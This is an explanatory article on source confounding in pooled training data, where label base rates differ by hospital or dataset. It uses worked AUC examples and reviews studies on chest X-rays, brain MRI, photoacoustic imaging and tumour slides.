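# Confounding by data source: when pooled training data have different label rates at each source

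## How different base rates mislead a model

Source confounding is a fault in machine-learning models trained on data pooled from several sources. A source is wherever a training example or its label came from, such as a hospital, a public image collection, a group of paid annotators, or a company that sells human judgements of chatbot answers. The fault can arise when the label is more common in data from one source than in data from another, and the inputs carry traces of their source. A model can then score well by recognising the source, regardless of what it has learned about the task. Papers on clinical text call this confounding by provenance.

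A source's base rate, or prevalence, is the share of its examples that carry the positive label. Differences in base rate are easy to confuse with two other problems. Two hospitals may apply different labelling standards, so that one radiologist writes "pneumonia" where another would not. Or a model may do badly on new data for reasons unrelated to label rates, such as a new scanner that takes blurrier pictures. In the example below, the two hospitals diagnose in the same way and the disease looks the same at each, which rules out both problems.

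### Two hospitals

Site A contributes 1,000 patients, of whom 40% are sick. Site B also contributes 1,000, of whom 5% are sick. (Perhaps A takes referrals from specialists and B does routine screening.) In the pooled data, site A supplies 88.9% of the sick patients (400 of 450) and 38.7% of the healthy ones (600 of 1,550).

Now take a model that ignores the patient and gives every case from A a higher score than every case from B. The usual yardstick for such scores is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with half credit for a tie. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. Draw one sick and one healthy patient from the pool. With probability 0.545 the sick one comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the model ranks them correctly. With probability 0.412 both come from the same hospital and tie. Only in the remaining 0.043 of draws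 does the model get the order wrong. Full credit for the correct pairs and half for the ties comes to 0.751, or more compactly:

AUC = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.889 − 0.387) = 0.751

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves more generally that the AUC of a score with only two values is the average of sensitivity (the share of the sick who get the high score) and specificity (the share of the healthy who get the low one). Muschelli also warns that half credit for ties can make a two-valued score look better than it is. Without it, this model's AUC would be only 0.545. The half credit seems fair here, though, because a real network's output varies a little from image to image, which would break the ties at random, about half of them in the right direction.

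Many readers would take 0.75 for a modest but real ability to diagnose. Within either hospital, the same model scores exactly 0.5.

### What a finding is worth

Most models will also learn something about the patient. Suppose a shadow on the image appears in 60% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. It is three times as likely in the sick, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it multiplies the odds of disease by three. At A the odds go from 40:60 to 120:60, a 67% chance of disease. At B they go from 5:95 to 15:95, a 14% chance. Both answers are correct, and a doctor who knew the disease rates at the two hospitals would reason the same way. But the shadow multiplies the odds by only 3, while learning that a case came from A rather than B multiplies them by almost 13.

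A third hospital now starts using the model. Its base rate is 5%, like B's, but it uses the same make of scanner as A and its images resemble A's. Out of 1,000 patients there, 220 have the shadow, and 30 of those have the disease. The model gives each patient with the shadow a 67% chance of disease, when the true figure is 14%. It gives each of the other 780 patients a 25% chance, when the true figure is under 3%. Across all 1,000 patients, the model's probabilities add up to about 342 expected cases, while the actual number is 50.

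The model's ranking of patients can become less accurate, as can its probabilities. The table gives the AUC of this model, which uses both the shadow and the look of the hospital. A model that used only the shadow would have an AUC of 0.70 in every row.

| Where the model ranks patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| The original pool, A and B mixed | 0.83 |
| Hospital A alone, or hospital B alone | 0.70 |
| A new hospital where every image resembles A's | 0.70 |
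| A new hospital where half the images resemble A's and half B's, with disease equally common in both halves | 0.60 |
| A and B again, with their base rates swapped | 0.33 |

At the hospital in the third row, the model predicts seven times as many cases as there are. Its AUC there still looks respectable because the model inflates every patient's predicted risk without changing their order, so a check on AUC alone would miss the problem.

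### When it does harm

Source confounding does harm only when base rates differ between sources, the input reveals the source, and the link between source and label changes between training and use. If hospitals A and B had the same base rate, knowing the hospital would not help predict the disease. If their images were indistinguishable, a model could not exploit a difference in base rates. If the model were used only at A and B, and their base rates stayed stable, the hospital cue would keep helping, and there would even be a case for giving the model the hospital's name as an input.

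Developers can check the first two conditions in the training data, but not the change in the link between source and label, because it happens after training. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for studying the problem in text, calls this change provenance shift. It defines the shift as a difference between training and use in P(label | source), the probability of the label given the source, which is the label's base rate at that source. The shift can happen without any new hospital. In one of the paper's examples, a site first contributes clinical notes that staff picked because they were likely to mention substance abuse, and later sends its ordinary notes. The rate of mentions drops, and the model overestimates it.

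Tan and colleagues also split the prediction into two factors, which helps to locate the fault. For features of the input that do not depend on the label, such as a hospital's house style, the prediction is a sum over sources:

P(label | features) = Σ P(label | source) × P(source | features)

If an image looks 90% likely to come from A, where the base rate is 40%, and 10% likely to come from B, where it is 5%, the model can estimate a 36.5% chance of a positive label (0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05) from the source alone, without using any information about the patient. The model may recognise the source accurately for years, but the base rate it learned for that source goes out of date, and better recognition doesn't correct it.

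### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually shuffle their data, train on most of it and test on the rest. This is an internal test because the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. If the two hospitals' developers hold back 400 of the 2,000 cases, the test set will contain about 200 from each site, with about 80 sick patients from A and 10 from B. The rule "A is riskier than B" works as well on these cases as it did in training. A larger test set of the same kind would only measure the misleading score more precisely. An external test uses examples from a source absent from training, so it could reveal that the rule fails there.

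Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat source cues as one kind of shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data, but not for the reason that matters, and so fails when conditions change. In their toy example, a network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Sorting by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels would all have passed the original test, so the test could not show which rule the network was using. Their real examples include a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from several hospitals, which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied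 in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

A recent audit of brain scans shows that a model can get a high internal score without using any anatomy. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined a widely used public set of 7,023 MRI images merged from three older collections. The images without tumours came from one collection and those with tumours from the others, so the base rates differed about as much as they can. The team trained a simple classifier only on properties of the image files, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings. On the official test split, it separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, the same measure as the 0.751 above. Eight standard image networks that used the scans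 themselves scored between 0.965 and 0.989.

This does not prove that the networks were using the source, as Vangala and colleagues note, because they saw only pixels resized to a common grid and never the file properties. But it does show that a score in the high nineties on this test is not evidence of having learned what a tumour looks like. Removing duplicates did not help either. Over a quarter of the test images had a near-copy in the training set, and deleting them changed the networks' balanced accuracy on the full four-class task by less than 0.01 on average. Balanced accuracy fell by only 0.03 on average when the team tested the networks on 559 images from another collection, but that collection was one of the three that made up the merged set, so the networks were being tested on new images from a familiar source.

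In the chest X-ray set that the team used as a control, a classifier based on file properties predicted the label with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 under cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training pool at random. The same kind of classifier scored 0.496 on the official test split, which is about chance. Someone who looked only at the random splits would have concluded that file properties predict chest disease almost perfectly.

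### How easily a model recognises a source

Different base rates can mislead a model in this way only if the input reveals its source. Computer-vision researchers have been testing whether images from large, varied datasets do so since *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced a game called "Name That Dataset". Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular collections and trained a simple linear classifier to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Differences in subject matter explain part of that, since some collections contain more city streets and others more single objects. When they repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five collections, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing, because the car pictures also differed between collections.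 For example, one had more side views and another had more racing cars.

In the same paper, Torralba and Efros show that classifiers can transfer poorly even without source confounding. They trained car classifiers on one collection at a time, always using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, so the base rates were identical and no classifier could learn to tell sources apart. Average precision, another measure of ranking quality, still fell from 53.4% on the collection used for training to 27.5% on the others. A drop on outside data is therefore not enough to show that a model exploited base rates.

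Modern networks are much better at identifying which collection an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) chose large web collections that they expected to be hard to distinguish and trained a network on a million images from each. On one set of three collections, the network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% for guessing. Its accuracy passed 80% on 16 of the 20 three-way combinations they tried. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the first set. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a check, Liu and He split a single collection into three arbitrary parts, and the network did no better than chance on new images, which shows that its accuracy on separate collections comes from real differences between them.

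A network can pick up these differences without being trained on source labels. Liu and He froze a network that had learned to fill in missing patches of images from an entirely different collection, then trained a single linear layer on its features to classify images by source. It identified the correct source 76.2% of the time. Features learned for another purpose can therefore already contain information about the source, which a model can use if the source happens to predict the label.

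Researchers disagree about what the networks recognise. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and shifted the colours, and accuracy stayed high, so they concluded that low-level traces were not the main explanation. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, make a strong case that this conclusion is wrong. The three collections differ in original image size, and shrinking every picture to a common size leaves faint marks that depend on its original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou fed meaningless computer-generated textures to the trained networks. When the textures were 100 pixels square, a common size in one of the collections, the networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to that collection. Networks trained only on the distortion that resizing introduces, with the picture itself subtracted, did slightly better than networks trained on the pictures. Saleknia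 and Sabokrou also grouped images by content, without using source labels, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time.

A model can predict a source's base rate as well from resizing marks as from image content such as a racing car. Which cue it uses therefore matters little for source confounding, though it matters a good deal to anyone trying to remove the cue. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried to suppress the marks by resizing every image in two steps, and accuracy at identifying the source fell from about 85% to about 70%, still double the chance level.

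The source of a medical image is even easier to identify, although medical images look far more alike to an untrained eye. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to tell which of four public collections, three American and one Spanish, a chest X-ray came from. As precautions, they used the same file format and size for all images, cropped them to the lungs, put black patches over the corners where hospitals place their markers, and included no patient in both the training and test sets. Their best network named the right collection for 99.28% of images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect recognition of the same four collections with a different network. Dack and Dai then removed everything except the tissue of the heart, the lungs and the large vessels around them, which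 a diagnostic model should rely on, and accuracy fell only to 98.96%. With only white outlines of the organs on a black background, accuracy was still about 89%.

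## Chest X-rays pooled from several hospitals

Source confounding became widely known through a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They wanted to know whether a neural network that learned to detect pneumonia at one hospital system would still work at another. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this for X-rays.

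Pneumonia appeared in the labels of 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Some of the gap came from differences between the patients. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Labelling standards probably widened the gap. The software that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two systems used. This makes the 34.2% figure less reliable as an estimate of how many patients had pneumonia, but it does not weaken the case for source confounding, because a network can exploit a difference in label rates whatever its cause.

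### Where the 0.931 came from

Zech and colleagues trained the same standard network once on NIH images, once on Mount Sinai images and once on both together. No patient had images in both the training and test sets. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training data | Test: both hospitals pooled | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
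| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, the best result in the study. But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Networks trained on just one hospital scored about the same on that hospital's patients, so pooling the data had barely improved the network's ability to tell sick from healthy patients within either hospital.

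After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It scored 0.861 on the pooled test set. The published counts are enough to reconstruct this figure. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive X-rays in the two collections (91.5%) and 27,881 of the 138,648 negative ones (20.1%). The formula for hospitals A and B then gives:

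AUC = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.915 − 0.201) = 0.857

The published figure of 0.861 is a little different because it covers only the held-out test patients, whose pneumonia rates differ slightly from those of the full data.

The same counts also account for the pooled network's AUC of 0.931. If we draw one positive and one negative X-ray at random from the pool, the positive one comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH 73.1% of the time. Both come from Mount Sinai 18.4% of the time and both from NIH 6.8% of the time. In the remaining 1.7%, the positive one comes from NIH and the negative one from Mount Sinai. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked patients within each hospital exactly as well as the pooled network did, would rank the positive image higher in all of the first group, 80.5% of the second, 73.3% of the third and none of the last. Its AUC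 would be 0.929.

So the network's best score is almost exactly what a model would get by sorting first by hospital and then by visible signs in the lungs. This does not prove that the network worked that way. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned how the two hospitals differ, yet it scored 0.862 on the pool, well above its score at either hospital. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, and portable scans look different from ordinary ones, so some comparisons between hospitals may be easy for any network.

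At Indiana, the pooled network's AUC was 0.815. Zech and colleagues also set a threshold on each test set that caught about 95% of the pneumonia cases, as a hospital might for screening. With these thresholds, the network raised false alarms for 29% of the negative X-rays in the pooled test set and 77% of those at Indiana.

The pooled network's internal score of 0.931 was a very poor guide to its performance elsewhere. At Indiana it scored 0.815. The other two networks scored lower there, at 0.725 and 0.756, so the table does not show that pooling made the network worse on outside data. The order of the three could be due to chance, because Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays and the 95% interval for the pooled network runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

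### Changing only the base rates

Natural comparisons like these leave many explanations open, because Indiana differs from the other hospitals in its patients, scanners and labelling. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled the base rates. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Exactly 5% of every cohort had pneumonia, and they deliberately varied only how those 1,000 cases were divided between the two hospitals. They also kept pneumonia equally common in men and women.

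The fourth column below applies the formula for hospitals A and B to each cohort's base rates, and the last two give the trained networks' measured scores.

| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
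| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the base rates were equal, the internal and external scores were nearly the same. As the difference between the base rates grew, the internal score rose and the external score fell.

All five cohorts had the same amount of data, number of sick patients and mix of hospital image styles, so none of these can explain why the internal score changed. Mount Sinai's looser labels might have made one hospital's cases easier to detect, but that is not a good explanation either, because the internal score rose whichever hospital had more of the cases.

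The evidence for the external fall is weaker. Zech and colleagues tested whether each network did worse at Indiana than internally, and all four networks from the unbalanced cohorts did. But the intervals for the Indiana scores overlap heavily across cohorts, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the worst. Unequal base rates also make the sick patients less varied. In the two severe cohorts, one hospital supplied only 10 of the 1,000 cases, so nearly all the pneumonia images used in training came from the other. That alone could hurt transfer a little, even if the network never used the hospital as a cue.

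Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The most influential cue was often the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital, because when the team divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

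Confounding by source can also affect a model trained and used at just one hospital, because a single hospital can contain more than one source. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable scans into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient scans and 32.8% in the emergency department scans. The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

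### What happens when a second hospital joins

Zech and colleagues studied one disease and one pair of training hospitals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) covered far more combinations and asked the more practical question of whether adding data from a second hospital helps a developer who already has data from one.

The researchers used four public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, one from the NIH, and PadChest from Spain. They trained networks to predict nine labels (seven diseases, "any of these diseases" and "no finding"). Base rates varied widely between collections. For example, fluid around the lungs appeared in 40.3% of CheXpert images and 6.0% of PadChest images, and a collapsed lung appeared in 9.3% and 0.3%. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions to each and nine labels gave 108 settings. In each setting, the researchers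 compared a network trained on the first hospital with a network trained on both, and tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals.

This test favors the second network, because it was trained on data from both of the hospitals in the test, while the first network was trained on data from only one. The second network still did worse in 47 of the 108 settings.

"Worse" here refers to worst-group accuracy. Compton and colleagues split the test patients into four groups (sick and healthy at each hospital), measured accuracy in each, and took the lowest. Hospitals A and B from the earlier example show how much this measure differs from AUC. A patient with the shadow has a 67% chance of disease at A and a 14% chance at B. A model that uses these probabilities and always picks the more likely label will call every patient at B healthy. It gets 60% of the sick patients right at A and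 none at B, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, although its probabilities are correct at both hospitals. A cruder model that ignores the hospital and calls everyone with the shadow sick gets 60% of the sick patients and 80% of the healthy ones right at each hospital, so its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

The measure thus counts a model's use of base rates as a fault even when the base rates are stable. That seems reasonable if the main concern is that doctors will miss sick patients at a hospital where the disease is rare. The 43% figure is therefore compatible with better average performance, and Zech's pooled network did have a higher AUC on the mixed test set than either network trained on one hospital.

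Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to a trade-off. Adding a second hospital's data provides more examples and more variety, and makes the training data more like the test data. But if the disease rate differs between the two hospitals, it also creates a correlation between hospital and disease.

To check that the networks were using the new correlation, the team split the test patients into two groups. The "shortcut group" contains the sick patients from the hospital with more disease and the healthy patients from the hospital with less. The "leftover group" contains everyone else. A model that used only the hospital to predict disease would classify everyone in the shortcut group correctly and everyone in the leftover group incorrectly. In 37 of the 47 settings where adding a hospital did harm, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group.

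The fall in the leftover group is less informative than it looks. The team selected the 47 settings where accuracy on the worst group fell, and in 44 of them the worst group belonged to the leftover group, so a fall there was close to guaranteed. The rise in the shortcut group is better evidence, because selecting the settings this way would not produce it.

The networks had the information they needed to identify the hospital. Compton and colleagues took networks trained only to detect disease and fitted a simple linear classifier to their internal features. It could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that the network had never seen in training. The same features predicted disease with an accuracy of only 70 to 80%. A network trained directly to recognise the source could separate MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy.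 It used only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of each X-ray, which is too small for a doctor to diagnose anything from.

Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart. With pneumonia it helped only occasionally and often did considerable harm, although base rates varied between hospitals for both conditions. An enlarged heart is easier to detect, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.36, against 0.16 for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from when the disease is hard to detect. They also mention another possible explanation, that hospitals differ more in how they label some diseases than others.

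### When balancing helped

If unequal base rates cause the harm, making them equal should remove it. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with less disease until its rate matched the other's. (Reweighting, which gives examples unequal weights instead of throwing them away, aims at the same result, but they did not test it.)

Removing images until the sources have equal pneumonia rates can eliminate most of a dataset. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of MIMIC-CXR's images and 1.3% of NIH's. NIH has about 113,000 images, including roughly 1,500 positives. For those positives to make up 6.8% of the total, the developer can keep only about 22,000 NIH images and has to discard the other four-fifths.

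Balancing improved the two-hospital network in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a second hospital had made performance worse. The balanced network beat the network trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45 settings. In the other 12, leaving out the second hospital would still have been better. Balancing also worsened results in 26 of the 61 settings where adding a second hospital had helped, probably because it reduced the amount of training data.

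The team therefore repeated the comparisons with every training set cut to the size of the first hospital's data. The table shows how often training on data from two hospitals gave worse results than training on data from one.

| Training data from two hospitals | Full size | Same size as one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original base rates | 43% of settings | 51% |
| Equal base rates | 27% | 16% |

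The right-hand column is more useful for understanding the cause, because neither extra nor lost data can affect it. Giving up images from the first hospital to add variety was about as likely to hurt as to help without balancing, but it hurt in only about one setting in six with balancing.

Equal base rates may not fully explain that improvement. Discarding healthy patients also makes disease more common in the whole training set, and a network trained on more disease tends to diagnose it more often. When the worst group consists of sick patients whom the network misses, this would raise worst-group accuracy even if the network had never used the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues avoided this problem by holding overall prevalence at 5%. The same caution applies to another of Compton's findings, that adding a hospital tended to do more harm when the disease was rarer there than at the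 first hospital.

Balancing can also fail because it makes hospital and disease independent only across the training set as a whole. They can still be related among patients whose images look alike. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that this can happen when the hospital can't be predicted perfectly from the image. In their data, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The hospital could be predicted from the atelectasis networks' features with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for the other networks. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from only one disease.

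### Evidence that more hospitals help

Other researchers have found that training on several hospitals improves results at a new one. In the largest of these tests, reported in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023) used 610,000 X-rays from the same four collections and a fifth from Vietnam. They used federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates to it without sharing their images. They left out one collection at a time, trained a network on 15,000 images from each of the other four, and tested it on the one left out. For comparison, they trained networks on the same total of 60,000 images from a single collection, except for the Vietnamese one, which had only 15,000.

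Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that training on several collections consistently gave better results on outside data. Their results are more mixed when the training sets are the same size. With one of the two network types, the combined network, trained on four sources, scored an AUC of 0.828 on PadChest, while the single-source networks scored between 0.758 and 0.824. But on CheXpert it scored 0.745, below the 0.765 of the network trained only on MIMIC-CXR. In most cases the combined network did about as well as the best single-source network, which is still useful because a developer usually cannot know in advance which source will be best. When the team used all the available images, the combined network beat every single-source network on all five collections.

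Smaller studies support the same conclusion. In *A multicenter clinical AI system study for detection and diagnosis*, a model trained to classify liver lesions on 3,167 cases from 15 hospitals was right 89.1%, 82.6% and 81.3% of the time at three outside hospitals. A model trained on the same number of cases from one hospital was right 84.6%, 81.0% and 80.1% of the time. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that combining collections significantly improved performance on outside chest X-rays. Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling*, trained on two equally large collections and found that drawing the same number of images from each at every training step raised the average AUC on a third from 0.82 to 0.86. Their method does not change each collection's disease rate, so it does not remove the correlation that worried Compton.

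Different measures explain most of the apparent disagreement between these results and those of Compton and colleagues. Base rates also differed between the sources in Tayebi Arasteh's data, but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues calculated AUC within one new collection at a time. In the earlier example, a model overestimated everyone's risk at a new hospital without any loss of AUC there. Worst-group accuracy can fall sharply in the same situation because it depends on which patients end up above the threshold.

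Intensive-care records show this pattern. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) predicted death, kidney injury and sepsis from 334,812 hospital stays in four American and European databases. Death rates among the patients they analysed ranged from 5.5% to 15.8%. Models trained on one database lost up to 0.21 in AUC when tested on another. Training on three databases and testing on the fourth usually did about as well as the best single database, with some exceptions for kidney injury. But the pooled models frequently overestimated patients' risks. Five training methods designed to improve transfer gave no consistent benefit.

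Some drops in performance on outside data are not caused by pooling, as with Torralba and Efros's car classifiers. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes X-ray networks that were each trained on a single collection and still scored much lower on outside data. Seven networks trained on MIMIC-CXR had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89 on new images from that collection, but between 0.50 and 0.58 on CheXpert. This drop may reflect the training set-up as much as the hospitals, however, because Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues got 0.765 when they trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert.

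Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that the main obstacle to transfer between X-ray collections is a difference in the labels rather than in the images. If two hospitals define "pneumonia" differently, equalising how often they use the label will not remove that difference. Transfer does not always fail, however. In *CheXternal* (2021), none of eight chest X-ray models did significantly worse than radiologists on images from an outside institution. The paper attributes this partly to larger and better public datasets.

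Whether to add a hospital's data therefore depends on which hospital it is and where the model will be used. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this choice for models that predict deaths in intensive care. They took one hospital whose own training data had all been used and considered adding data from 11 others. Some additions improved the models and others made them worse. They argue that a new source can make the training data less like the patients the model will serve, and they suggest measuring this difference on a small sample before adding a hospital's data.

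This advice is sensible, but it would not have prevented the drops in accuracy that Compton and colleagues found. Their test data included the new hospital, so adding that hospital to the training data made it more similar to the test data, yet accuracy on the worst group still fell in 43% of settings. A developer would need to compare base rates as well as overall similarity.

### Varying the correlation directly

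Hospitals differ in so many ways at once that comparing them rarely isolates a cause. In one task of a recent X-ray competition, images showing curvature of the spine made up 80.3% of the internal test set and 35.4% of the external one, and the two sets also differed in resolution, brightness and the direction of the X-ray beam. The organisers warn in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) against attributing the performance gap between the two sets to the hospital alone.

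In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this by comparing two machines of the same model at one German hospital. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of laser light into the body and records the sound waves tissue produces when it absorbs the light. The team had calf images from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.

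The machines left different marks on their images. For instance, one had broken sensors that produced streaks, and the other had sensors that responded slightly too early. The researchers wrote a five-step procedure to correct such faults, and it removed most of the visible differences. A network trained to identify the machine from the corrected images still reached an AUC of 1.0, and 0.98 on patches of tissue only 3 millimetres square. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

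Bender and colleagues then built training sets with nine different levels of correlation between machine and disease, measured by the phi coefficient. Phi is 0 when the two are unrelated and reaches 1 or −1 when all the sick people are on one machine and all the healthy people are on the other. Every training set had 96 people, half of them sick and half on each machine, so the amount of data and the overall prevalence stayed fixed, as in Zech's experiment. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, one machine had 36 sick people and 12 healthy ones, and the other had 12 sick and 36 healthy.

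For testing, they used 64 people, 16 for each combination of machine and health. They measured the networks' accuracy separately in each group, then calculated what the overall result would be if the groups had been mixed in other proportions. The share of sick people whom a network would detect at a test correlation of φ is:

sensitivity(φ) = (1 + φ)/2 × sensitivity on machine 1 + (1 − φ)/2 × sensitivity on machine 2

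So one small test set could show how a network would perform under any relationship between machine and disease, including the reverse of the one in its training data.

Networks trained on data with no correlation between machine and sickness performed about equally well whatever the correlation in the test data. Those trained with a correlation of −0.5 did well when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger negative one, and got steadily worse as it weakened and reversed. They also tended to classify people on one machine as sick and people on the other as healthy. This bias was evident even at a correlation of 0.25, which in these training sets means that 62.5% of the people on one machine were sick and 37.5% on the other. It grew with the correlation until, at the extremes, the networks' predictions depended entirely on the machine. Heatmaps showed that, as the correlation grew,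 the areas influencing the predictions also shifted from the middle of the tissue towards noisy areas and even the space above the skin.

By the same formula, the correlation between hospital and pneumonia in Zech's natural pool of Mount Sinai and NIH images is 0.49. The comparison is rough because the coefficient stays low when a disease is rare, even if the confounding is severe. In Zech's severe cohorts, one hospital had 99% of the cases, but the correlation was only 0.22.

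The study's two machines were different versions of the same model, and machines of the same version might be harder to tell apart. The estimates are also imprecise because each test group had 16 people. Bender and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker where the source is harder to recognise or the disease is easier to see, which agrees with Compton's contrast between pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

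Balancing the training data worked better here than correcting the images. The machines could still be identified perfectly from the corrected images, while networks trained on balanced data showed no significant difference in accuracy between machines. Those networks' early layers still contained information about the machine, and Bender and colleagues warn that this could cause problems if someone reused the networks as a starting point for another task.

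## Tumour slides that carry the mark of the hospital

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of tumour samples that pairs microscope images with genetic and clinical records. It draws on far more sources than the chest X-ray studies did. Dehkharghanian, Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, traced 8,579 of its diagnostic slides to 141 institutions, some of them companies that supply tissue. Of these institutions, 57 contributed only one type of cancer, though the true number may be slightly lower because some appear under more than one name. Researchers have used the collection to train networks that predict a tumour's type, its mutations or the patient's survival from the image, often without testing them on slides from elsewhere.

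A slide picks up traces of its hospital throughout its preparation. The laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin and wax, then stains it with haematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that colour cell nuclei purple and most other material pink. The shade depends on the recipe and on how long the tissue sits in the dye. The scanner's calibration, magnification and file compression also affect the image. Hospitals also treat different patients, so the tumours can differ.

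### How well networks recognise the hospital

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which site had submitted a tumour slide, using slides from more than 3,000 patients across six common cancers. The average AUC for telling one site from all the others ranged from 0.964 in one type of lung cancer to 0.998 in kidney cancer. Networks given only clinical information, such as age, ancestry and stage, averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the success of the networks trained on slides.

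The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every slide towards a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, and converting the slides to greyscale made the site hardest to identify. Even so, the AUC for identifying the site stayed above 0.850 for every method and cancer. Normalisation made the average colours more alike but barely changed the texture, the pattern of light and dark in neighbouring pixels. Texture is also hard to standardise safely, because it carries information about the tumour.

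As with web images and chest X-rays, networks pick up these traces without being trained to recognise the source. Dehkharghanian and colleagues fitted a small classifier to the features of a network trained on everyday photographs. The classifier identified the right institution for 70% of slides from the 24 largest contributors. Accuracy rose to 86% with features from KimiaNet, a network of the same design trained to distinguish cancer types in TCGA. Knowing the cancer type narrows down the hospital, but that cannot fully explain the improvement, because KimiaNet's features also did better within every cancer type, by 14 percentage points on average. Dehkharghanian and colleagues infer that KimiaNet had learned to use the hospital as a clue to the cancer. That is plausible, although training on pathology slides for any purpose might make a network more sensitive to stains.

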